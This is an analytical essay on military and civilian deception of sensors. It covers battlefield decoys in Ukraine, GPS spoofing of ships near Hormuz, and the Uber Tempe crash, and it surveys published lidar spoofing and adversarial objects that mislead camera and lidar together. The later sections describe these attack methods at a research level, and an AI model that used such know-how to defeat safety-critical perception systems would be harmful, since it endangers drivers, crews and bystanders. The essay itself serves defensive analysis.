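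There is reasonable evidence that the mannequins exist. The claim that Russia intends them to fool machine vision is an inference, and their appearance doesn't specifically support it, because they would look like soldiers to a human drone pilot too. They might fool drones, but neither report describes a drone attacking a mannequin, with or without AI.

Ukraine used mannequins much earlier in the war. War on the Rocks, an American magazine on military affairs, describes a video of Russian tanks attacking a trench south of Kharkiv in which mannequins stand upright. The Russians may have shelled the trench because they saw the figures, or they may have been shelling it anyway.

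The dummy launcher is better documented. In early December 2026, Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published drone footage of a mock-up of a Russian launcher called the Kozerog. In Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, the brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, explains how he thinks the trick works. After Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search the area the shots came from. They find the dummy first because it stands in the open, and may overlook the real weapon hidden nearby. Falin also described a wrecked tank that the Russians had camouflaged to look like the one that had been firing, while the working tank sat nearby in a better-hidden shelter.

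This kind of decoy exploits the fact that an operator searching for one gun has little reason to keep looking after finding something that looks like it. The dummy has to be close to the real weapon because the operators know roughly where the shots came from. Once they recognise it as a dummy, though, they know to search nearby for the real one.

The footage shows that the dummy existed and that someone eventually recognised it. Falin inferred Russia's intentions, though the inference is sensible. How often such dummies work is unknown, and footage like this can't show it, because a brigade can only publicise the ones it has recognised. If other dummies deceived its operators completely, the brigade may have counted them as destroyed launchers.

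### Maurin's case for deceiving the whole chain

Maurin argues that armies should now try to deceive the entire automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as the enemy commander. This goes further than Turner Shaw's article in Small Wars Journal (2026), which urges the US Army to train small units in deception because they can assume enemy sensors see them. Maurin wants units of every size, from a section of soldiers to a corps, to coordinate their deceptions so that false signs in one place support those in another.

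On the night of 5 January 2025, near the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk, Maurin's unit didn't know who held a particular trench, but it knew the Russians were listening to its radio. Maurin called the command centre, pretending to be in the trench and in need of help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person leaving a bunker and checking the trench. Maurin concludes that the Russians had heard the call and sent the soldiers to investigate. The timing makes this likely. If so, the false call both deceived the Russians and revealed who held the trench.

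But the call deceived people. Maurin acknowledges that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result", and that not every targeting chain is automated. Maurin founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys to reproduce the signatures of military units, and so would benefit if armies accepted the proposal.

Maurin expects a decoy either to create a false picture for an automated system or, if that fails, to use up analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity before the system rejects it. The second effect is plausible for analysts. If checking a report takes 30 seconds, 20 false reports an hour take up 10 minutes and 100 take up 50 minutes. The effect is less plausible for software, because a typical detector does about the same amount of calculation on an image with fifty dummies as on one with none. Tracking software has more work when there are more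 objects to follow, but an army can add computers faster than it can train analysts.

Maurin's measure of success is more useful than the claim about classifiers because it can be checked without knowing anything about the enemy's software. A deception succeeds if the enemy spends more on engaging the decoy than the decoy cost, or if it frees the deceiver to act elsewhere. By this measure, the Parodiya drones probably succeed when Ukraine shoots missiles at them, but there is no evidence either way for the mannequins.

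### How well people and software recognise decoys

Armies can retrain their software on known decoys, just as they can on tyre-covered aircraft, and Maurin concedes that a decoy may work only until they do. Ukraine has plenty of examples to train on, since many Gerberas and Parodiyas have fallen there.

Retrained software might distinguish a Gerbera from a Shahed by its shape in a camera image, but probably couldn't do so with a radar that measures only the strength of the echo, if the lens works as intended. Training on the outside of a Gerbera also won't teach the software to tell whether there is a warhead inside. A 2019 commentary in War on the Rocks anticipated part of this problem, arguing that recognising fakes requires known genuine examples, and that an enemy could spoil these by adding signs of fakery to its real signals. An armed Gerbera has a similar effect, because it is a real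 weapon that looks like a known fake.

There is very little published evidence on how often anyone correctly distinguishes decoys from Shaheds. An expert quoted in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds* says it is hard to tell them apart until they have been shot down, especially at night. Frontliner says Ukrainian air defences can't tell them apart. Neither source gives an error rate. Other drones can be hard to identify too. Rozouvan (2026), in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*, quotes a Ukrainian defence industry official who said in June that even the type of a jet-powered drone was hard to identify unless it had been shot down.

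Robitaille reports that image-recognition software is getting better at spotting wrong textures and shadows, and that many decoys don't give off convincing heat. Manufacturers have responded with inflatable launchers that contain heaters and imitate the real weapon's radar echo. Robitaille also cites US military studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which camouflage and decoys greatly reduced attacks on the correct targets, and a 1987 NATO exercise in which a decoy misled a helicopter pilot from 200 metres away. The studies and the exercise tested people, long before modern detectors existed. The best result for software still comes from Doom and colleagues, whose radar classifier had trained on similar fakes.

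Better recognition would be worth much more to a crew with missiles than to one with cheap interceptors. Suppose that software recognises 95% of decoys but also mistakes 5% of armed drones for decoys. In the raid of 100 drones, a crew that trusted the software would fire 50 fewer shots and ignore two or three armed drones. If the crew were firing $500,000 missiles, it would save $10 million for each armed drone it let through, which might be worthwhile over open country. With $2,500 interceptors, it would save only $50,000 for each, which is about the price of a Shahed and probably far less than the damage the drone would do, so a crew with enough interceptors would do better to shoot at everything.

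## False satellite navigation signals in the Strait of Hormuz

False satellite signals make a navigation receiver miscalculate its own position, whereas a decoy drone misleads a radar crew about what is in the sky. After the Iran war began on 28 February 2026, false signals affected more than a thousand ships in and around the Persian Gulf, and some stationary ships appeared to move in large circles. The attack does not require the target to use a trained model, because the ships' receivers did a fairly simple calculation correctly with false inputs.

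### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of transmission. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. A signal from 20,000 kilometres away takes about a fifteenth of a second. The receiver's clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which makes every distance wrong by the same amount. For satellite i,

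ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance, x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position and |x − sᵢ| is the true distance between them. The speed of light is c, and b is the receiver's clock error. A position has three coordinates and b is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites.

Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so small timing errors can cause large errors in measured distance. But a delay that is the same for every satellite leaves the calculated position unchanged, because it adds the same distance to every ρᵢ and the equations still hold for the same x if b rises by the length of the delay. When the delays are unequal, a change in b can't account for them all, and the calculated position moves.

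A one-dimensional version shows both effects. Transmitters A and B stand at opposite ends of a straight road 100 kilometres long, and a receiver stands 40 kilometres from A. The two unknowns are the receiver's position and its clock error, so two signals are enough. The receiver's distance from A is (100 + ρ_A − ρ_B)/2.

| Delay added | Measured distance to A | Measured distance to B | Calculated position | Calculated clock error |
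|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 km | 60.0 km | 40.00 km | 0 |
| 1 microsecond on both signals | 40.3 km | 60.3 km | 40.00 km | 1 microsecond |
| 1 microsecond on A's signal only | 40.3 km | 60.0 km | 40.15 km | 0.5 microseconds |

In the last row, the receiver's calculated position has shifted by 150 metres, and its two measurements don't reveal the error. With more satellites than unknowns, a receiver could check whether the signals are consistent and reject a single false one. This check fails if all the signals are false but consistent with each other. Todd Humphreys, the engineer who commented on Russia's striped vehicles, explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that a spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna.

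Because the false signals all come from a single antenna, they travel the same path to a given ship and are delayed by the same amount. The ship's receiver includes this shared delay in its clock correction, so the delay doesn't change the calculated position. Receivers on two ships 20 kilometres apart will therefore calculate the same position if they use the same false signals. This probably explains why groups of ships have appeared to be at one airport.

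### What the receiver reports

A jammed receiver typically reports a loss of signal and gives either no position or an erratic one, while a spoofed receiver gives a false position that looks normal. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency draws the same distinction in guidance issued on 1 October, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

Jamming and false signals often occur together. In an earlier Yachting Monthly article, an expert named Faragher explains that a jammed receiver loses the real satellites, starts searching again, and may then accept false signals. Most current receivers cannot check whether the signals are genuine, because their designers did not expect electronic warfare.

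Reports from the Gulf often call all of this interference "jamming". "Spoofing" is more accurate where ships appeared to be at airports, because losing satellite signals would not by itself make a receiver calculate a position at an airport.

### From February to November 2026

Most of the early figures come from Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking data and analysis. Its *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf* counted more than 1,100 affected vessels within 24 hours. About a dozen, including tugs, appeared to be at Al Hamra airport in the United Arab Emirates, others at the Barakah nuclear power plant, and hundreds in circles off the coasts of the Emirates, Qatar and Oman. One very large tanker waiting off Qatar appeared in six areas in a day.

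The false tracks changed shape over the next ten days. heise's *Iran War* reports that zigzags had replaced the circles after about a week. On 10 March the tracking platform MarineTraffic showed ships off the Emirates apparently sailing in straight lines towards the strait. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that playback exposed these tracks as false because they did not match the headings the ships were reporting.

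The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a multinational naval body that warns merchant ships of danger, described significant interference in its bulletin of 10 March and counted over 600 disruption events in a day (JMIC, 2026). UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), which collects reports from ships, reviewed the situation in August in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Interference | Traffic through the strait | Source |
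|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours of the war | More than 1,100 ships affected | Just under 100 transits, about a third below normal | Windward |
| Early March | Over 600 events in 24 hours | 4 tanker transits in the week to 9 March | JMIC |
| End of March | Sporadic and localised | 11 tanker transits in the week to 30 March | JMIC |
| Early August | Below the March peak | About 90% below normal | UKMTO |
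| Late September | Recurring, as in earlier reports | About 30 US-assisted transits a day | JMIC |
| Mid-November | Persistent in the strait, increased in the Gulf | About 34 US-assisted transits a day, against 138 in total before the war | JMIC |

The interference eased in spring but never stopped, and by November it was growing again. Harding (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, that up to 1,000 ships a day were being targeted, close to the figure for the first day of the war.

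### Did the interference stop the ships?

Shipping traffic collapsed in the week the false positions appeared, but missiles and drones were also hitting tankers that week. Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) called these attacks the primary reason for the fall in traffic. Iran had also announced that it was closing the strait, and Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports that leading insurers were cancelling war-risk cover. Gidron's *Q1 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the stranding of over 800 vessels to the closure.

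The timing supports this explanation. By the end of March the interference had become sporadic, yet only one or two tankers a day were getting through. If false positions had been the main obstacle, more ships would probably have sailed once the signals improved. In August, UKMTO judged physical threats a greater concern than electronic ones.

Interference can restrict traffic even without missiles. In October 2025, months before the war, Qatar suspended all maritime navigation because of GPS problems, then let it resume two days later, but only in daylight (Freight News' *UKMTO warns of AIS jamming in Red Sea region*). Interference can also contribute to accidents. In June 2025, during an earlier conflict between Israel and Iran, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided in an area of intense interference, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. The location alone doesn't prove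 that false positions caused the collision.

The effects of interference and attacks are harder to separate in the autumn of 2026, because both increased. JMIC had recorded 119 incidents across the region by 24 September and 181 by 12 November. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level since Iran war* (2026) found more reported attacks in October and November than in the war's other months. US-assisted traffic nevertheless rose slightly between the two JMIC bulletins, so American help may have mattered more to shipowners than the interference did.

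### What tracking firms can count

Windward and MarineTraffic infer interference when ships broadcast impossible positions. They don't measure satellite signals on board, so their counts could easily omit a ship whose broadcast position is off by 300 metres in open water, or one that has stopped broadcasting.

The figure of 1,100 is also less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Windward first gave it for a 24-hour period, but a later Windward article gives it for the first two weeks of the war. *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (Bethel and Daniel, 2026), co-written by Windward's chief executive, Daniel, gives it for the whole first quarter. However, Windward counted more than 1,650 ships on 7 March alone (*GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*). The 24-hour period is the most credible because Windward reported it at the time and it fits the count a week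 later.

Ship & Bunker's *Q3 Was the Most Dangerous Quarter for Global Shipping* (2026) cites an even larger figure from Windward, 124,235 vessels affected between July and September, but does not state the area. The world's merchant fleet has only about 110,000 ships, so the figure probably includes small craft or counts some vessels more than once. Windward's worldwide figure for the last quarter of 2025 was about 6,700, with 57% of events in the Gulf. Interference surely increased, but a change in counting method may explain part of the eighteenfold rise.

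### Who is responsible

Humphreys is "quite certain" that Iran is doing the spoofing, probably from a tall tower or a tethered balloon on its coast. He suspects the circles are the default pattern of some cheap spoofing devices. Military analysts cited by heise also suspect Iran, but in March nobody had claimed responsibility. US forces were reportedly jamming as well, to protect their sites from drones and GPS-guided weapons, so their jamming may have affected some of the ships.

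Suspicion of Iran dates back to at least 2019, when the US Department of Transportation warned shipping companies about Iranian GPS interference and a US defence official told CNN that Iran had put jammers on Abu Musa, an island near the strait, according to BICOM, a British research organisation that focuses on Israel. Ships had also received radio calls from unknown speakers who falsely claimed to be on American or allied warships.

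The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use, forbids false or misleading signals. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* records formal requests to Russia and Israel to stop interference affecting their neighbours. Israel promised in 2025 to transmit only against imminent threats and for no more than 15 minutes at a time, and the complaints stopped. No comparable finding against Iran appears to be public. Humphreys thinks the rules leave armed forces considerable room. The ITU's board has said that a war between two countries doesn't excuse either of them from its obligations to other countries, but in practice it can only urge a government to stop.

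### How one ship's error reaches the others

Large ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio beacon designed in the 1990s to prevent collisions. It broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed. The beacon takes its position from the ship's GPS receiver, so when the receiver calculates a wrong position, the beacon broadcasts it to every ship and shore station in range.

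Humphreys considers this more dangerous than the original error. An experienced crew whose display shows its ship on dry land knows that the receiver has failed, and can steer by radar and by eye. But the crew can't correct what nearby ships see. Two tankers heading towards each other at 12 knots each close the gap by about 740 metres a minute. If one crew's display shows the other tanker 3 kilometres too far away, that crew will think it has four more minutes than it does, and such ships need kilometres to slow down or turn. The strait is only 21 miles wide at its narrowest point, and before the war 130 to 150 vessels passed through it on an average day.

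Tracking platforms on shore collect the same broadcasts and sell them to insurers, banks and oil traders. Windward found ships falsely placed at Assaluyeh and other Iranian ports, which could set off sanctions alerts about ships that had never gone there. Such alerts are false positives, like a decoy reported as a tank, and they occur without anyone tampering with the bank's software. The energy data firm Kpler told customers that it was filtering out false port calls and crossings of the strait.

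Some crews switch AIS off. This stops the false broadcasts and may make the ship harder to attack, since JMIC says Iran puts particular pressure on ships that broadcast. But it also removes the ship from other crews' AIS displays. According to Ship & Bunker, more than half of the September transits didn't show up on AIS.

### Ships that lie about themselves

On 22 November 2026, an Iranian supertanker called the Khat Shekan appeared on tracking sites, and by the next day seemed to have sailed past the US naval blockade. The ship very likely doesn't exist. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that it had no International Maritime Organization number, which a ship keeps for its whole working life, and no recorded voyages before that weekend. The name means "Line Breaker", and analysts suggest Iran may have been sending a message.

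Other ships are real but broadcast another ship's identity. Before the war, tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil sometimes used the identities of scrapped ships. This is possible because AIS has no built-in way to verify what a ship reports.

| | Ship's own GPS position | AIS broadcast | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals | Wrong | Repeats the receiver's error | Impossible tracks, radar, a look at the coast |
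| Borrowed identity | Can be right | Names another ship | Records of scrapped ships, photographs |
| Invented ship | None | Entirely made up | No registration or past voyages, empty sea at the stated position |

Analysts call all three "AIS spoofing", which hides who is deceiving whom. False satellite signals deceive the crew as well as others. This attack is physical because the signals enter through the receiver's antenna, before the receiver has recorded a position. When a ship broadcasts a borrowed identity, its crew or owner is responsible for the deception, and its satellite receiver may be working perfectly.

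A false AIS message is close to the boundary between physical and digital deception. It resembles a physical attack in that it reaches a shore station by radio and the sender needs no access to the station's computers. But the station accurately records a message with false contents, as an eavesdropper does when a soldier lies over the radio. Someone could produce the same ghost ship by inserting the message into a tracking company's database, which would be an ordinary digital attack. Public reports don't establish how the Khat Shekan's messages reached the tracking sites.

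The distinction affects the choice of defence. With better satellite receivers, the tugs that appeared to be at Al Hamra airport would have reported their true positions, but better receivers can't stop an owner from broadcasting the identification number of a ship that no longer exists. Detecting that requires comparing the broadcast with shipping registers and with radar or satellite images. Bethel and Daniel sensibly recommend such cross-checking as standard practice, though Windward has a commercial interest in the advice because it sells this service.

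### Inertial navigation and radar

An inertial navigation system measures its own acceleration and rotation and works out how far it has moved from a known starting point. Because it receives no outside signal, a false transmission can't reach it. Its weakness is drift. In the first minutes, a constant error a in the measured acceleration produces a position error of

½at²

A constant accelerometer error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, makes the calculated position wrong by 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Better instruments drift more slowly, but all eventually need an outside correction, usually from satellites. If the satellite position is false, the correction adds that error to the calculated position.

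Inertial measurements readily expose sudden jumps in reported position, such as a tanker appearing to move 50 kilometres to an airport in a second. A false position that changed gradually would be harder to distinguish from drift. Most merchant ships have no inertial system and make a rougher version of the same calculation using a compass and a speed log.

Radar gives the distance and direction of a coastline without using satellites. In June 2025, Forbes-Gearey of the insurer West advised crews in the Gulf to compare GPS with radar and visual bearings (*Safety Alert Persian Gulf and GPS Spoofing*), and the EU's maritime security centre gave similar advice in March 2026. But radar shows another ship only as an echo, without its name or destination. Nor is radar always independent of GPS, which also sets ships' clocks and helps regulate their radar equipment, according to Radionavigation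 Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026). Visual checks depend on daylight and clear air, and during the 2025 interference some ships sailed only by day.

Crews also need practice. Harding reports that shipping companies have begun retraining crews in traditional navigation.

### Better antennas and signed signals

Real satellite signals arrive from all over the sky, while signals from one spoofer arrive from one direction, usually near the horizon. A group of small antennas can compare when a signal reaches each of them, work out the direction it came from, and reduce sensitivity in that direction. This helps against both jamming and spoofing, but it works less well when interference comes from many directions at once, because the group can suppress only a limited number of directions.

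Two ordinary antennas, one at the bow and one at the stern, could help a tanker detect false signals. Real signals would give two positions about 300 metres apart, while false signals from a single transmitter would give nearly the same position for both antennas.

The Dutch survey company Fugro has fitted several ships with new antennas and filtering software, and its chief executive says the equipment "makes a difference already". MarineLink's *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit* (2026) gives no measurements of the improvement. The $28 million loss in the title includes losses from restrictions on ship movements, so jamming alone cost less. Fugro sells positioning services, so it may have an interest in praising the equipment, but it also needs equipment that works because its survey ships depend on accurate positions.

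Europe's Galileo satellites authenticate the data in their civilian signal with a kind of digital signature, so a receiver with the right software can reject forged data. But the receiver calculates its position from when signals arrive, which the signature doesn't cover. A genuine signal that has been delayed still has a valid signature, and, as the road example shows, unequal delays are enough to move the position. Military signals offer more protection because they encrypt the pattern that receivers use for timing, so an outsider can't generate it in advance. Authentication also can't restore a signal that jamming has drowned out. A receiver that rejects false signals and can't pick up the real ones reports no position, which is safer than a wrong one but leaves the crew to navigate by other means.

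Merchant ships would struggle to use most of this. Humphreys says their receivers are perhaps 15 years out of date, and that some use only one frequency from the American GPS satellites, whereas a smartphone can use four satellite systems. Refitting a fleet is slow and expensive. A captain whose tablet has a better receiver may not dare to rely on it, because an insurer might refuse to pay after a collision if the crew had used unapproved equipment.

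Navigation by other radio signals is promising but not ready for most ships. The engineer Zak Kassas and his team used signals from mobile phone masts to navigate a vehicle for nearly five kilometres through the Mojave Desert under deliberate GPS jamming, with an error of a couple of metres. Phone masts are scarce at sea, though ships in a narrow strait may be able to receive some signals. According to the British guidance, many alternatives to satellite navigation are not expected to be available at scale soon.

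### Merchant ships and military receivers

The Hormuz interference shows that false signals can mislead many working receivers at once, outdoors and for months. Nobody has shown anything similar for printed patches. The attacker also didn't need to know what software each ship used, because all civilian receivers use signals in a public format.

The ship counts don't show how military receivers would perform. Many military receivers use encrypted signals, and some also have antenna arrays and inertial systems. A warship facing the same interference might keep satellite navigation, or lose it and carry on without it. Cheap drones with civilian receivers would probably be affected more like the merchant ships, but they fly higher, move faster and may carry other sensors, so a percentage measured on tankers wouldn't apply to them.

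Navies do depend partly on civilian ships' broadcasts. The US forces enforcing the blockade expect merchant ships to keep AIS on unless a threat prevents it, and by 11 November they had redirected nearly 150 vessels. A false signal for a tanker that doesn't exist could waste a patrol's time, and a real tanker broadcasting another ship's name could avoid attention. There is no evidence that the Khat Shekan misled the US Navy, which can check broadcasts using its own radars and aircraft.

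Ships may not have been the intended target. Humphreys says Russia began spoofing around places Vladimir Putin visited, probably to stop drone attacks, and that Israel used spoofing extensively in 2024 against missiles from Iran and Hezbollah. If the signals in the Gulf were also meant to divert drones or missiles, the number of ships affected is a poor measure of how many weapons they diverted.

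## Whether combining several sensors defeats deception

A false satellite signal can make a tanker's GPS place the ship at an airport, but the ship's radar will still show the actual coastline. Sensor fusion relies on the same kind of check. Zhang and colleagues argue that a printed patch over a valuable target would not fool a radar or a system that analyses radio intercepts, so an opponent would have to deceive several sensors at once. The argument is sound for printed patches, because ink hardly affects a radar echo, but how much protection fusion gives depends on how the software combines the reports and whether one cause can mislead several sensors.

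### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine three sensors is a majority vote. Suppose that a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each miss 10% of objects, and that their misses are independent. The vote misses an object when two or three of them miss it:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now add a 5% chance that a single cause blinds all three, such as a hill between the aircraft and the target. The vote then misses

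0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 7.7%

Nearly two thirds of these misses occur because the hill blocks all the sensors at once. Adding more sensors to the same aircraft would not prevent them, since the hill would block those too.

Shared causes of sensor failure can be hard to spot in advance. *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) describes a test in which electromagnetic interference with a ship's heading sensor made the radar display jitter wildly, because the radar needed the heading to orient its picture. Digital and analogue radars from different manufacturers reacted in much the same way, so a second brand of radar using the same heading sensor would not have helped. Wright still favours combining sensors, because comparing them can expose slow damage, such as malware that disables a camera's pixels a few at a time.

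The calculation also assumes that misses happen by chance, but an opponent can choose which sensor to defeat. If a launcher's crew keeps its radio silent, the receiver detects nothing, so the camera and the radar must both detect the launcher to form a majority. At least one of them misses it 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), almost twice the miss rate of the radar alone. If the crew also hides the launcher from the camera with a net, the vote is always two to one against a detection, however clearly the launcher appears on radar.

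Other rules have different weaknesses. The table assumes that each sensor also reports an object in 10% of the places where there is none, and leaves out the shared cause.

| Sensors that must report the object | Real objects missed | False reports at empty places | Real objects missed if the radio is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 27.1% | 1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% | 19% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

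The first rule suits an army that expects camouflage, and the third suits one that expects decoys. In the scenario Zhang and colleagues imagine, at least one of the three sensors detects the launcher, so a strict majority vote could discard the only correct report.

Software can also give more weight to a more reliable sensor. Suppose that the radar reports an object at only 1% of empty places, that the camera still does so at 10%, and that an object is as likely to be there as not. If the radar reports one and the camera doesn't, the odds that it is real are

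(0.9 / 0.01) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 10 to 1

With this weighting, the system would find the launcher under the net. It would also accept a false radar echo that the camera doesn't confirm, because the 1% figure is for a radar that nobody is trying to deceive.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No attacker was involved, but the crash shows that a vehicle with many sensors can detect someone several seconds in advance and still fail to react.

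The vehicle was a modified Volvo with one lidar (a laser rangefinder), eight radars and eleven cameras. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driving system had reported no sensor failures. Its report includes a timeline of how the software labelled the pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
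| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go partly from its earlier positions, known as its track. But whenever the label changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions:

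v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Someone 4 metres from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second will reach it in just under 3 seconds. Software that has discarded x₁ can't calculate this. Uber's software treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

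At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and could have stopped in roughly 40 metres within the software's braking limits. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to stop. It then delayed braking for another second because Uber had built in a pause to guard against false alarms.

The lost track was only one of several causes. The NTSB found that the human operator, who had been looking down towards a phone, would probably have had time to avoid the crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. In Volvo's simulations, that system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

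Zhang and colleagues use the crash to argue against simple voting. They infer from the timeline that the software relied on individual sensors instead of fusing their data, but the NTSB says it did fuse the data, giving priority to some sensors and to recent observations. They also say a majority vote would have failed because two of the three sensor systems did not detect the woman correctly. But radar and lidar had both detected an object by 5.2 seconds before impact, so a vote would have established that something was there, though not that it was a pedestrian, because the software never classified it as one.

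Regardless of this detail, they recommend that fusion software keep a continuous history of every object and match each new detection to that history, whatever its current label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Zhang and colleagues cite the NTSB as reporting that the updated system would have prevented the collision.

An attacker might be able to cause the same fault deliberately. In recorded driving data, *SoK* switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracking software dropped the car's original track, and the new track was too short to support a prediction. *SoK* changed the labels directly, so the test doesn't show that paint or a patch could do it. But using a pattern to make a truck's label flicker is probably easier than using one to hide the truck. Keeping a continuous history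 of each object would help against flickering labels, but it could also prolong a mistake, for example if the software attached a decoy's position to the real launcher's track.

### How lidar measures distance

A lidar sends out a short pulse of laser light and times the echo. The pulse travels to the object and back, so the distance is

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. An echo after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) means that the object is 30 metres away. By repeating this in many directions, the sensor builds a cloud of points that shows the shape of its surroundings.

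The sensor may not be able to distinguish an echo from another laser's pulse. If a false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the real one left, the sensor can record a point 15 metres away in empty air. Enough of these points in the right arrangement look like a car. False pulses can also hide an object. If they are stronger than the real echoes, the sensor may record wrong distances in those directions, so the points that would have formed the object appear elsewhere.

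According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), early attacks on lidar added a few hundred points to a scan. The best can now alter 99% of the points within an angle of 83 degrees, about 7,000 points, or remove almost every point within 80 degrees. *ATLAS* (2026) notes that attackers need to know only the sensor's scanning pattern, which is public, and don't need access to the detector. These attacks exploit the sensor, as false radar echoes do. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) studies a version that uses mirrors, which can redirect the lidar's own pulses.

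Spoofing a moving lidar is still difficult. *SoK* reports that angle and distance limit these attacks, and that false objects within 5 metres are particularly hard to create. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable form so they can reject foreign pulses, but researchers have found ways to attack some of these lidars too.

Fusion should be able to catch many false laser points, because they can leave the camera's picture unchanged. But a single camera measures direction much better than distance, so its picture may be consistent with false points that lie on the same line of sight as a real car but closer. *SoK* describes an attack that altered only the lidar data, but in a region selected so carefully that the lidar outweighed the camera in the fused result.

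An inertial sensor provides a better check on some attacks, including false satellite signals. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false pulses to mislead software that works out a vehicle's position from lidar scans. They then detected the attack by comparing the result with the vehicle's inertial measurements.

### Objects that mislead camera and lidar together

A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects lidar. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed the shape, which affects both the lidar points and the camera's pixels. They calculated small deformations that would make a self-driving car's software miss ordinary objects such as a traffic cone. A deformed cone could pass for a worn or broken one. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the software.

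| Test | What had to miss the object | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Object added digitally to recorded driving scenes | Camera and lidar, fused | Over 90% success |
| 3D-printed object in a miniature scene | Camera and lidar | 85% to 90% success at 20 positions |
| 3D-printed object in front of a vehicle's lidar | Lidar only | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Complete driving system in a simulator | The whole system | 100 collisions in 100 runs, none with a normal cone |

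The printed object clearly worked under laboratory conditions. But the test on a real vehicle used only lidar, and the test that used both sensors was done in miniature. An 85% success rate across 20 positions is also compatible with a true rate of little more than 60%. When Cao and colleagues tried the objects on fusion software they were not designed for, the average success rate was about 75%.

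The deformed cone also hides only itself, so to hide a launcher this way, an army would have to reshape the launcher or build a shell around it that both sensors missed.

Zhang and colleagues wrote in their 2022 report that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor. This was already out of date for cameras and lidar. It may still be true of their own combination of camera, synthetic aperture radar and radio receiver, since no published test appears to show a single calculated object misleading all three.

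*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes a later design meant to mislead camera, lidar and automotive radar together. The object has a smooth metal surface to deflect radar waves, a coloured patch for the camera and reflective properties that interfere with lidar. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) designs objects using only the confidence scores of the detectors it attacks, so an attacker needs to query a copy of the detector but doesn't need to know its weights.

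*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes two coordinated signals instead of one object: projected infrared light for the camera and false points for the lidar. Khan and Hasan used no projector or laser. They inserted matching false cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded scenes, and the software reported 85.5% of them. They copied the false objects from real ones in other scenes, so it is not surprising that the software reported most of them. Their results table gives no success rate for the lidar points without the matching picture, so it doesn't show how much the agreement between sensors mattered. Outdoors, both signals would have to line up at the same place within about a tenth of a second while the target vehicle moved.

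### From a sensor error to a wrong action

An attack that defeats sensor fusion may still fail, because tracking and planning software may correct or ignore the error. *SoK*, which reviewed 121 papers, argues that a sensor error matters only if it survives all of these stages and changes what the vehicle does. Researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or positioning against a system that fused its sensors. The success rates of the other 55 are therefore weak evidence of what a complete vehicle would do.

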